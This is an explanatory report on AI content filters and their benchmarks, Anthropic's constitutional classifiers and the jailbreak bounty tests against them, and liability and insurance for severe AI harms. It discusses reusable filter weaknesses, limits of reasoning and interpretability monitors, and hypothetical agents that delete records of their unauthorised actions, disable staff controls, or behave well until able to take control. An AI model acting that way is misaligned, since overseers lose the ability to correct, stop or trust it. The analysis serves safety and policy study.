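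How much protection a buyer gets depends on the product. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety flagged at least 90% of requests involving hate, sex or self-harm, which it is built to grade, but only 51% of CBRN requests and 7% of hacking requests. Waibl and colleagues could run it only once, so the figures are rough, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither test included Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, so the bank in the earlier example can't look up results for its own product.

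### Why the results changed

Some of the improvement comes from newer filters. Qwen3Guard is a language model with about eight billion parameters, trained to judge whether text is harmful, so it has some of the general understanding of language that the weakest products of 2025 lacked.

Waibl and colleagues also ran each specialised product only on the job it was made for, so LLM Guard and Prompt Guard no longer appear in the weapons results. Of the two products that appear in both sets, Llama Guard 4 flagged 70% of the weapons questions in the first test and 77% in the second, a small difference given that the questions were new. Lakera Guard went from 63% to 98%, but its false-positive rate also doubled, from about 10% to 20%, so it may have become stricter rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

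Settings and prompts can matter as much as the choice of product. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "Controversial", for content that is neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. Its detection rate is 94.9% when that label counts as harmful and 82.3% when it doesn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was ten percentage points more accurate with a longer prompt than with the short one that Waibl and colleagues used for every general model, so their results understate how accurate it can be.

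A filter can also score well for the wrong reason. Ministral 3B led the first run with about 97%, but a model from the same Mistral family had written some of the test requests. The researchers suspected this had helped Ministral, so they had an unrelated model reword those requests. Ministral's score fell to 94% while the other systems' scores barely moved, so it had probably been picking up on the related model's writing style.

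### What the detection rates leave out

All these figures are for clearly harmful or clearly harmless requests. Many real questions about dangerous subjects are ambiguous, such as a student's question about how a pathogen spreads. Waibl and colleagues expect such cases to increase false positives but did not measure this.

A separate test of disguised requests covered 14 general models and five products that specialise in detecting attacks. GPT-5.2 flagged 90.5% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 15.9% of the harmless ones. Lakera Guard flagged 95.3% of the harmful requests but also 81.9% of the harmless ones, so it was mostly reacting to the disguise. The test did not include content filters such as Qwen3Guard, so their excellent results on weapons apply only to undisguised requests.

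The two tests also don't measure whether an answer would help anyone build a weapon. Waibl and colleagues did not check the harmful answers in their collection for accuracy, because filters are meant to recognise the type of content. A filter therefore gets the same credit for blocking a useless recipe as for blocking one that works. This makes sense for a company worried about a screenshot in the press, since a chatbot that confidently gives instructions for a poison is embarrassing even if the instructions are nonsense. The working recipe matters far more to a developer worried about mass casualties.

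Averages are also a poor guide to how a filter will fare against an expert, because filters don't fail at random. Someone who finds a weakness can use it again for the next question. Suppose a project requires answers to eight dangerous questions and a filter misses one dangerous question in ten. If the misses were random, the chance that all eight get through on the first attempt would be 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. For someone who can reuse a weakness, the chance of getting all eight answers may be close to 100%. Neither test used attackers who study a particular filter and adapt to it, and neither covered long conversations or AI agents.

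### Ten severe requests in 100 million

False positives become a serious problem when almost every request is harmless. Suppose a developer receives 100 million requests, of which ten are serious attempts to get help with a weapon. A filter with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate catches nine of them but also flags about a million harmless requests, so only one in roughly 110,000 flagged requests is a real attempt.

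The developer can't solve this by having people read everything the filter flags. At one minute each, a million requests would take one person more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. If the filter blocks them automatically, it turns away a million requests from legitimate users to stop nine harmful ones.

A test with 300 harmless requests is too small to show whether a filter is good enough for this job. Waibl and colleagues point out that a filter that flags none of the 300 could still have a true false-positive rate of up to 1.3%, which would mean 1.3 million mistakes across the 100 million harmless requests considered here. Showing that the rate was below 0.05% would require several thousand harmless requests without a single false alarm. The bank's chatbot gets far fewer messages, so it can tolerate a false-positive rate that would be unworkable for a large developer.

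### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic built a filter specifically for severe misuse as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy commitments. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how it works.

1. The researchers write a list of rules, which they call a constitution, describing what the filter should allow and what it should block. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for instance, while help with acquiring restricted chemicals is not.
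2. A model without the usual training to refuse writes thousands of example requests and answers on both sides of the line.
3. Software rewords and translates the examples and adds known kinds of attack, so that the filter sees more variety.
4. The researchers train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers, adding ordinary harmless text to reduce false positives. The second classifier updates its judgment with every token and can stop an answer partway through.

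If a new danger appears, the researchers can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real cases. This helps with severe risks, because nobody wants to collect thousands of real attempts to build a weapon. But a company could in principle use the same method to enforce a bank's rules on investment advice.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most dangerous questions in a field. They chose this goal because a person without expertise would need detailed, reliable answers at many steps and couldn't tell which ones were wrong. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, though participants did extract some harmful information.

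That version refused far too many legitimate requests, so the researchers trained an improved one focused on chemical weapons. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of attacks held out of its training, while the same model without the filter refused 14%. The filter raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 380,000 extra refusals per 100 million requests, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

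### A cheaper second version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces this overhead by checking in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier like the one Goodfire used to detect hallucinations. For each token, the probe multiplies the working model's internal numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to produce a score. Because the model has already computed those numbers, the probe adds very little computation. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about eight billion for even a small separate language model.

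The probe passes about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, which leans towards harmful. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues also had the filter judge each answer together with its question instead of on its own.

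Paid testers attacked four versions. An attack counted as a serious flaw if it alone got detailed answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions. "Detailed" again meant at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answers.

| Version | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
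| One filter that reads both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first version in the table added about as much computing as the 2025 filter did, but the last one adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. Its 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic in which Anthropic recorded what the filter would have blocked. At that rate, it would flag about 50,000 of the 100 million requests, compared with a million for the filter with a 1% false-positive rate. Most of the 50,000 would still be harmless.

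The evidence that the last version is also the hardest to break is weaker. At the previous version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed about 1.7 serious flaws, so finding only one could easily be luck. Even the first version's rate would have produced only about four. The comparison of refusals also depends on which baseline is used. Cunningham and colleagues stress the drop from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own rebuild of the older design refused only 0.073%.

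Nobody in the paid programme found a way to get all eight answers from either two-stage version. Experts outside the programme found one for the version without the probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. That version was designed for severe misuse, and BELLS and BELLS-O leave out experts like the ones who defeated it.

Anthropic has since tried to find such weaknesses itself. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of building an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the hundreds of participants in its paid programme combined. The company compared the system with the participants on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared the goal met on October 6. It wanted the system because it may one day face more sophisticated attackers than the programme can imitate, including state-backed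 teams.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own filters. Waibl and colleagues left out the constitutional classifiers because developers use them on their own models and don't sell them separately. A fair comparison with commercial filters would give the same skilled attackers equal time against each, which neither BELLS nor BELLS-O did.

The history of these classifiers partly supports both sides of the dispute. Anthropic started the work because of its framework, before customers asked for a weapons filter. But it developed the second version largely because the first was too expensive and refused too many requests for wide use, and paying customers notice both problems. Commercial pressure made this protection against severe risks cheap enough to run on everything.

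### Loss of control and monitors that read a model's internals

Waibl and colleagues took three of their harm categories from the EU's list of systemic risks. They left out the fourth risk on the list, loss of control, as "not applicable to supervision-system evaluation". They don't fully explain why, but the reason may be that each test item is a request or an answer that people can label harmful or harmless by reading it. An AI agent escaping control may never write anything that looks harmful.

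A bank employee might ask an agent to tidy up some old log files, and the agent might delete the record of its own unauthorised actions, then reply that the job is done. Both the request and the reply would look innocent. To catch the deletion, a monitor would need to see what the agent did and what it had permission to do. Waibl and colleagues left such agents out of their test, so even a perfect score on it would not show whether a filter could stop one.

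Monitors like Apollo Research's Watcher check an agent's actions, and some also read its written reasoning, though that reasoning may be becoming less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads only text could miss a plan the model never writes down.

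Interpretability offers another way to look for such plans. Anthropic's team used to focus on a complete account of how neural networks work, a long-term project with no obvious customer. According to Lindsey, it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read a model's internal activity. Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on tools that translate this activity into text, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. In this case, long-term research has led to improvements in everyday products, while Hobbhahn hopes that work on customers' problems will help long-term research.

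## Whether liability and insurance reach severe harms

Anthropic built its weapons classifiers to follow its own framework rather than in response to a lawsuit. Whether fear of lawsuits would lead a developer to build such protections depends on how much the developer could lose. In a catastrophe, that may be far less than the harm the developer causes.

### What a developer saves by preventing a catastrophe

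Suppose a developer has assets A, its model could cause harm H, and a safeguard reduces the yearly probability of that harm by Δp. On average, the safeguard saves society:

Δp × H

But the developer saves at most:

Δp × min(H, A)

Here min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A. The developer can't pay out more than it has, and company law usually protects its shareholders' other property.

Suppose A is $100 billion, H is $5 trillion, and the safeguard reduces the annual probability from 0.3% to 0.2%. Society gains 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion a year. The developer saves 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year, which is 2% of society's gain.

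Now suppose the same developer faces 50,000 ordinary claims a year, over matters like privacy, copyright and self-harm, at an average cost of $40,000 each. A filter that prevents a fifth of them saves 0.2 × 50,000 × $40,000 = $400 million a year. The developer keeps the whole saving because it would have paid all of these claims.

The difference is even larger for a safeguard that makes a catastrophe smaller without making it less likely. If an early-warning system limited the damage to $1 trillion instead of $5 trillion, the developer would still lose everything it had, so the system would save it no money.

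| Project | Yearly saving for the developer | Yearly saving for society |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that prevents 10,000 ordinary claims | $400 million | $400 million |
| A safeguard that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 0.3% to 0.2% | $100 million | $5 billion |
| A warning system that cuts the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion | $0 | $12 billion |

If each project cost $150 million a year, a developer that considered only its legal bills would buy the filter and reject the safeguard and the warning system. But the safeguard's benefit to society would be 33 times its cost, and the warning system's would be 80 times its cost.

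The developer would probably save less than the formula implies, because victims have to win in court. They might not be able to prove where an attacker got help, or that the developer was careless. If they had a 30% chance of winning, the safeguard would save the developer only $30 million.

However, a large developer could pay for many of the harms that legislators call catastrophic. SB 53's property-damage threshold is $1 billion, and a company with $100 billion could cover a disaster of that size many times over, though proving liability may still be difficult. A developer would also bear a larger share of more severe losses as it grew. With $1 trillion in assets, it would bear 20% of a $5 trillion loss. But much of a technology company's value comes from its expected profits, which the disaster might wipe out.

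The formula also leaves out motives other than money. People who run AI companies presumably don't want to cause a pandemic, even if no court could ever make them pay for it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people the company's conduct materially affects. This duty lets directors spend more on safety than the formula would justify, but it doesn't give a stranger harmed by the company's model a right to sue over how they struck the balance.

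### Shavell's judgment-proof problem

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A judgment-proof company, meaning one that can't pay for all the harm it might cause, has too little reason to take care. It also has too little reason to buy liability insurance, since much of the coverage would pay for losses that the company would never have paid for itself.

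In the example, full insurance against the catastrophe would cost at least 0.3% × $5 trillion = $15 billion a year, before the insurer's expenses and profit. Without insurance, the developer's own expected loss is only 0.3% × $100 billion = $300 million a year, so no developer would choose to buy the insurance.

Shavell's analysis also shows that the developer's incentive to adopt the safeguard depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so adopting the safeguard saves it $100 million. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would treat the safeguard as reasonable care, adopting it removes the developer's whole expected liability of $300 million, which makes a $150 million safeguard worth buying.

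This result weakens the case for strict liability for AI, but it assumes that courts know which precautions are reasonable. A court might fault a company for not installing a filter that every rival uses, but it is much less likely to fault one for not inventing a better test for deception. Strict liability gives companies a reason to look for precautions that courts don't know about, at least for harms they can afford to pay for.

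### Weil's proposal for smaller cases

Weil, who wants tort law at the centre of AI governance, agrees that ordinary damages are inadequate for severe harms. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. His post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* faults current American law for requiring victims to prove negligence and for greatly limiting punitive damages.

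He would fix the first fault by applying strict liability. American law already does this for activities that are uncommon and can endanger others even when people are careful. His examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are dynamite blasting that injures a passer-by and a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand. He thinks frontier AI development belongs in the same class.

His more unusual answer to the second fault is punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for the victim's loss, normally to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would use them to charge developers for "uninsurable" risks, meaning those of harm so large that no court could enforce full payment. The developer would pay after a smaller accident that showed it had been running such a risk. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, the aim is for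 developers and deployers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

A simplified version of the calculation divides the expected catastrophic harm among the smaller cases likely to come first:

punitive damages per case = p × H ÷ n

Here p is the probability of catastrophe that the developer created, H is the size of the catastrophe, and n is the expected number of related smaller cases.

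Suppose an AI agent that manages a hospital's computers disables the controls that let staff stop it, and the disruption costs the hospital $10 million. Experts conclude that releasing the agent created a one in 10,000 chance of similar behaviour causing a $5 trillion catastrophe, so the expected catastrophic harm is $500 million. If the release was likely to produce five cases like the hospital's, the court would divide that sum among them, adding $100 million to each award.

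The developer now expects to pay $500 million for the catastrophic risk while it still has the money. If a new safeguard halved that risk, and the courts recognised this, the developer's expected bill would fall by $250 million, the same amount society would gain. With ordinary damages, the safeguard would save the developer at most $5 million on the catastrophe.

### Objections to punitive damages

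A developer could avoid the smaller cases without reducing the catastrophic risk. After the hospital case, for instance, it might stop selling the agent to hospitals but keep training the model the same way. Weil accepts this objection in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and responds by giving heavy weight to elasticity, which measures how much efforts to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk.

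Suppose the measures that would cut cases of agents disabling their controls by 10% would also cut the risk of a catastrophe by 8%. The elasticity is then 0.8, and a large award makes sense. Correcting a chatbot's errors about bereavement fares would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so a case like Jake Moffatt's should attract no extra damages. Under this rule, a company would learn that some embarrassing failures matter far more than others, which it can't learn from ordinary damages. But someone has to estimate the elasticity, and the defendant will hire experts to argue that it is near zero.

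The probability of catastrophe is no easier to estimate. If one expert put it at one in 100,000 and another at one in 1,000, the punitive damages in the hospital case would be $10 million by the first estimate and $1 billion by the second. Weil hopes technical safety researchers can lay the groundwork for these estimates. Without much better measurements, the size of an award would depend mostly on which expert the court believed.

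American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. The $100 million award in the hospital case is ten times the hospital's loss, and a $1 billion award would be 100 times. Courts might treat Weil's awards differently because they would charge for a risk rather than punish outrageous conduct, but a developer would appeal.

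The method can also fail for the most dangerous systems. If a model had a 5% chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe and only one smaller case was likely to come first, the formula would give damages of $250 billion. Our developer has only $100 billion, so it would again be judgment-proof. Weil points out that once an award would bankrupt a company, a larger one can't deter it further.

In a piece for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to cause a smaller accident first. If a model behaved well until it could take control, for example, courts would have no earlier harm to rule on. Weil also concedes that liability can't sensibly make one laboratory pay when its progress pushes rivals to move faster and take less care.

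Other legal scholars, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, would give tort law a smaller role, mostly filling gaps until regulators write proper rules. Weil replied that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on people who have no say. His reply is stronger for harms that a developer can pay for and courts can trace than for the catastrophes his punitive damages are meant to cover, because those damages would require legislators or judges to change the law before the accidents happen.

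Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that broad strict liability can make customers pay for insurance twice. People who are injured often have health insurance already, and a company that must insure itself against the same injuries passes that cost on through higher prices. This is a good objection to strict liability for every faulty chatbot answer, but it is weaker against a rule limited to severe harms, where the victims' own insurers might also be unable to pay.

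### Requiring developers to insure

If a developer's own assets are too small to cover a severe harm, the law could require it to carry insurance. In February 2026, Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which Weil was to propose insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

Insurance increases the money available to victims. It also gives the insurer a reason to check the developer's precautions, because the insurer would have to pay for a disaster. If the insurer charges less when safeguards are better, the developer saves money each year by adopting them, even if no disaster happens.

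But the insurance has to be large to make much difference. If our developer bought $50 billion of cover, the money at stake would rise from $100 billion to $150 billion. The most the safeguard could save the developer and insurer together would rise from $100 million to $150 million, which is still only 3% of its benefit to society. If the insurer couldn't tell a safe developer from a reckless one, it would have to charge both the same, with no discount for safety.

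Insurance also depends on liability. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, and a developer that expects to win every lawsuit has no reason to buy coverage. California's working group on frontier AI suggested in a draft report that insurance alone could make companies bear their costs. The Institute for Law & AI disagrees in its comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), arguing that insurance probably won't work without liability.

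The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* explains that the directive was meant to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies.

### How insurers have responded

Insurers have lately been more interested in excluding AI than in covering it. Older business policies did not mention AI, so they could cover losses from it that nobody had priced. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" cover that insurers found in their ordinary policies about 20 years ago.

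In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three forms:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some invasions of privacy.
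- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

An insurer that adds CG 40 47 to a policy removes cover regardless of the size of the harm, whether a chatbot's advice hurts one person or a disaster hurts a thousand. The exclusion would probably not have affected Air Canada, because Moffatt's loss was purely financial, and general liability policies mostly don't cover such losses.

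Filings of the exclusions have spread quickly. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. But Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies evidence about AI risks to insurers, told Hinton that an insurer that has filed a form with a state regulator may not have added it to any customer's policy. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the forms until customers renewed their policies.

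Allen (2026), in the CSIS paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that insurers' withdrawal could make businesses slower to adopt AI. He thinks a stronger US market for AI insurance would speed up adoption, and he proposes four policy changes to help build one.

Insurers' withdrawal of coverage could also increase businesses' demand for guardrails. A bank whose insurer used to pay for defamation claims now has to pay for them itself, so a filter that prevents them is worth more to it. The bank gains no similar reason to prevent a $5 trillion catastrophe, which would bankrupt it with or without insurance. Exclusions may therefore shift companies' spending further towards preventing ordinary harms.

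### Why insurers fear many claims at once

Insurers can cope with frequent accidents if the accidents are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, costing $100 million in total. If the claims are independent, the total will usually be between about $40 million and $160 million, so an insurer with $200 million set aside can nearly always pay.

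Suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and a single fault in it has a 1% chance each year of causing a claim at every one of them. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other.

Lyons gives the example of a factory where a badly adjusted AI vision system could pass a whole run of defective products before anyone noticed, producing thousands of identical claims. Insurers also have little history of such losses to use in setting prices. A fault in a model used by thousands of companies would produce similar claims on a much larger scale.

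Some insurers sell AI policies, which Kenneally describes as usually narrow, with limits that can be low for the risks involved. She finds that they mostly serve frequent losses of limited size. She also found a smaller group of incidents that would be hard for conventional insurance to absorb because they involved deaths, consequences for national security, or failures at many insured companies at once. Current AI insurance thus focuses on much the same harms as guardrail products, and for similar reasons, because companies have enough experience of ordinary losses to price them and can afford to pay for them.

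### Anthropic's warning to investors

In the registration statement it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also warned that its safeguards might fail to stop malicious users from getting help with dangerous weapons.

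Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). Companies list everything that might go wrong in such documents, partly so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned. Although the warning therefore doesn't show that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is likely, it does show that a leading developer doesn't count on insurance to pay for one.

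Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The catastrophe in our example would cost more than 3,000 times as much.

Sellers also reports that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from certain claims. For example, AI developers commonly offer business customers indemnities against copyright claims. An indemnity is uncapped if the contract sets no maximum.

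This moves some ordinary liability from deployers back to the developer, which is in a better position to fix the model. It may also slightly weaken the deployer's incentive to pay for its own filter against the same claim. But in the case of severe harms, a developer can't pay more than it has, even if its promise is uncapped. If 1,000 customers each had a valid claim for $1 billion after the same disaster, they would be owed $1 trillion, and a developer with $100 billion could pay at most a tenth of that. People with no contract would compete with those customers for the same money.

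### AIUC-1 and the deployer's agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, wants to use insurance to raise safety standards. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Cristian Trout, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist compare the idea to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which they say rewarded safer building and punished reckless building. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC and Trout consults for it, so all three have a commercial interest in the argument. Dattani is also on the board of METR and Kvist on that of the Center for AI Safety, both of which work on severe risks.

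AIUC combines insurance with a standard, AIUC-1, for businesses that sell or use AI agents. An auditor checks a company's controls, testers try to make its agent fail, and the results help an insurer decide what to cover. A bank could use the resulting certificate to compare suppliers, and an insurer could use it to avoid insuring careless ones.

The standard has six parts: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Most of the requirements address a deployer's ordinary worries, such as leaked data, invented answers, offensive replies and agents that take unauthorised actions. Two requirements in the society part aim to prevent severe misuse, one covering cyberattacks and the other catastrophic misuse involving CBRN weapons.

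For both of these, a company may either implement guardrails or document them, so a bank that rents a model from Anthropic could rely heavily on Anthropic's own tests and classifiers. This division of labour is reasonable, but if the developer's classifier has a weakness, every certified company that relies on it shares that weakness, and their certificates offer no independent protection.

A certificate for an agent also doesn't show how well the developer protects its model weights or what the model does when the developer uses it internally.

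Insurance for ordinary deployers could still reach severe risks if an insurer with many customers used its prices to put some pressure on developers. Suppose it covered 500 companies and charged each one $20,000 a year less for using a model whose developer let outsiders test its weapons safeguards. The companies would save $10 million a year in total, and a developer that refused the tests might lose their business. But the insurer would offer this discount only if it thought weapons safeguards affected the claims it was likely to pay, and a policy with a low limit exposes it to very little of a pandemic's cost.

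### The record of cyber insurance

Supporters of AI insurance often point to computer security. In the 2010s, insurers grew nervous about cyberattacks because they couldn't assess the risk. Tech Policy Press credits that nervousness with making certain protections standard across industry, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. On this account, insurers' reluctance to cover AI could likewise push companies to improve their safeguards to get cover.

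Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are more sceptical. They wrote just after California passed SB 53, which, unlike the vetoed SB 1047, does not focus on liability. Their wider work on cyber insurance suggests that insurers are not very good at making their customers safer. Attackers change their methods, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones. An insurer that demands expensive precautions may also lose customers to a less demanding rival.

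Lawsuits can even make it harder to learn from failures, as Schwarcz and Wolff found in an earlier paper with Daniel Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. After a breach, a company's lawyers often take charge of the investigation and discourage technical experts from writing a full report, because the victims might obtain it and use it in court. The company and its insurer then know less about how to prevent the next breach. The same practice would be a serious problem for Weil's proposal, which depends on detailed evidence from smaller accidents.

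Existing security measures may not help much with AI either. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and asked whether any standard cyber control would have prevented or substantially reduced the harm. She found no useful control for 329 of them, or 92%. In the other 28, standard controls would have helped partly but would not have fully prevented the harm. Multi-factor authentication, for example, can verify an employee's identity but not whether an AI system's decision is correct or within its authority.

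Kenneally's business depends on insurers needing new kinds of evidence, and public reports probably overrepresent strange or dramatic failures. Even so, the result weakens the assumption that insurers can reuse what they learned from cyberattacks. They would have to find out which AI controls work, and they probably could for ordinary harms. For example, an insurer might cover 10,000 companies, half of which use a certain monitor. If 100 companies without the monitor made a claim in a year and only 50 with it did, the insurer would have good evidence that the monitor was worth a discount.

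An insurer would have almost no claims data for pricing severe harms. If five frontier developers each had a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe every year, an insurer covering all five would wait 67 years on average for its first claim. It would have to set prices from laboratory tests, the developers' own reports and accidents at other companies. A regulator would use much the same sources, but it can demand this information from every developer, including those that choose not to buy insurance.

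## Where safety research and engineering effort goes

Customers, courts and insurers all give AI companies reasons to work on ordinary harms. Yet up to early 2025, companies' papers mostly moved away from subjects like bias, privacy and bad medical advice, which suggests that this pressure was not pulling researchers away from severe risks. It does seem to affect products. After families sued over teenagers' deaths, two chatbot companies changed their services within weeks.

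### What companies publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified them in three steps. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington).

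1. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "alignment" and "risk", which removed about half the papers.
2. An OpenAI model judged whether each remaining paper was really about safety or reliability, which left 1,178.
3. The model put each of these into one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, or privacy and security.

Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. They divided the credit for joint papers, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half the paper.

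The companies' safety papers focused on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly of models not yet released. Research on ethics and bias came largely from universities. The companies' choices matter to the whole field because other researchers cited the safety work of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more than that of any of the six universities.

A separate keyword search of all the papers looked for risks in everyday use.

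| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together these subjects accounted for 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. No paper in the search covered addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which is what guardrail products do.

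A bank's lawyers would worry about nearly everything in the table, so the table is poor evidence that fear of lawsuits controls safety research. Hallucinations and coding errors are a partial exception. The companies published fewer than half as many papers as the universities overall, but almost as many on these problems, which matter to nearly every paying customer.

### The view that everyday harms are the neglected ones

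Strauss and colleagues think companies neglect the harm their products are already doing, and they blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes first. Other critics have the opposite concern, that commercial work crowds out work on severe risks.

Strauss and colleagues argue that testing a model in a laboratory can't show how it will behave in a product. A deployer adds its own instructions, documents and filters, and people may use the result every day for months. A business that rents a model may also lack the guardrails the developer puts in its own chatbot. The researchers found little or no published research on how many deployers install guardrails or how well those guardrails work.

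Developers have records that could answer such questions, but those records could also contain evidence of bias, leaked data or manipulation that someone could use to sue them. Strauss and colleagues therefore propose giving approved researchers and auditors access to the records, with legal protection for companies that cooperate. They compare this to American banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from lawsuits over good-faith reports.

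This argument also weakens the evidence from the paper count. If companies keep quiet about everyday harms because of liability, they may be doing much more work on those harms than they publish. An engineer who stops a chatbot from leaking addresses has little reason to write a paper about it, and the company's lawyers may prefer that nobody does. The count could therefore miss most liability-driven work while including much of the work on severe risks.

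The explanation based on philosophy is also harder to test than the count. A company might publish on alignment because its staff fear a catastrophe, or because alignment improves its product.

### Safety research that improves the product

An earlier survey suggests that the second motive matters. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It included only research relevant to large-scale misuse or accidents, so its figures can't be used to compare research on severe risks with research on ordinary ones.

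| Research area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Reliable behaviour in unusual situations or under attack | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 |
| AI that seeks power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| New kinds of AI that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Deliberately building misaligned models to study them | 1 |
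| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling a model that may be misaligned | 0 |

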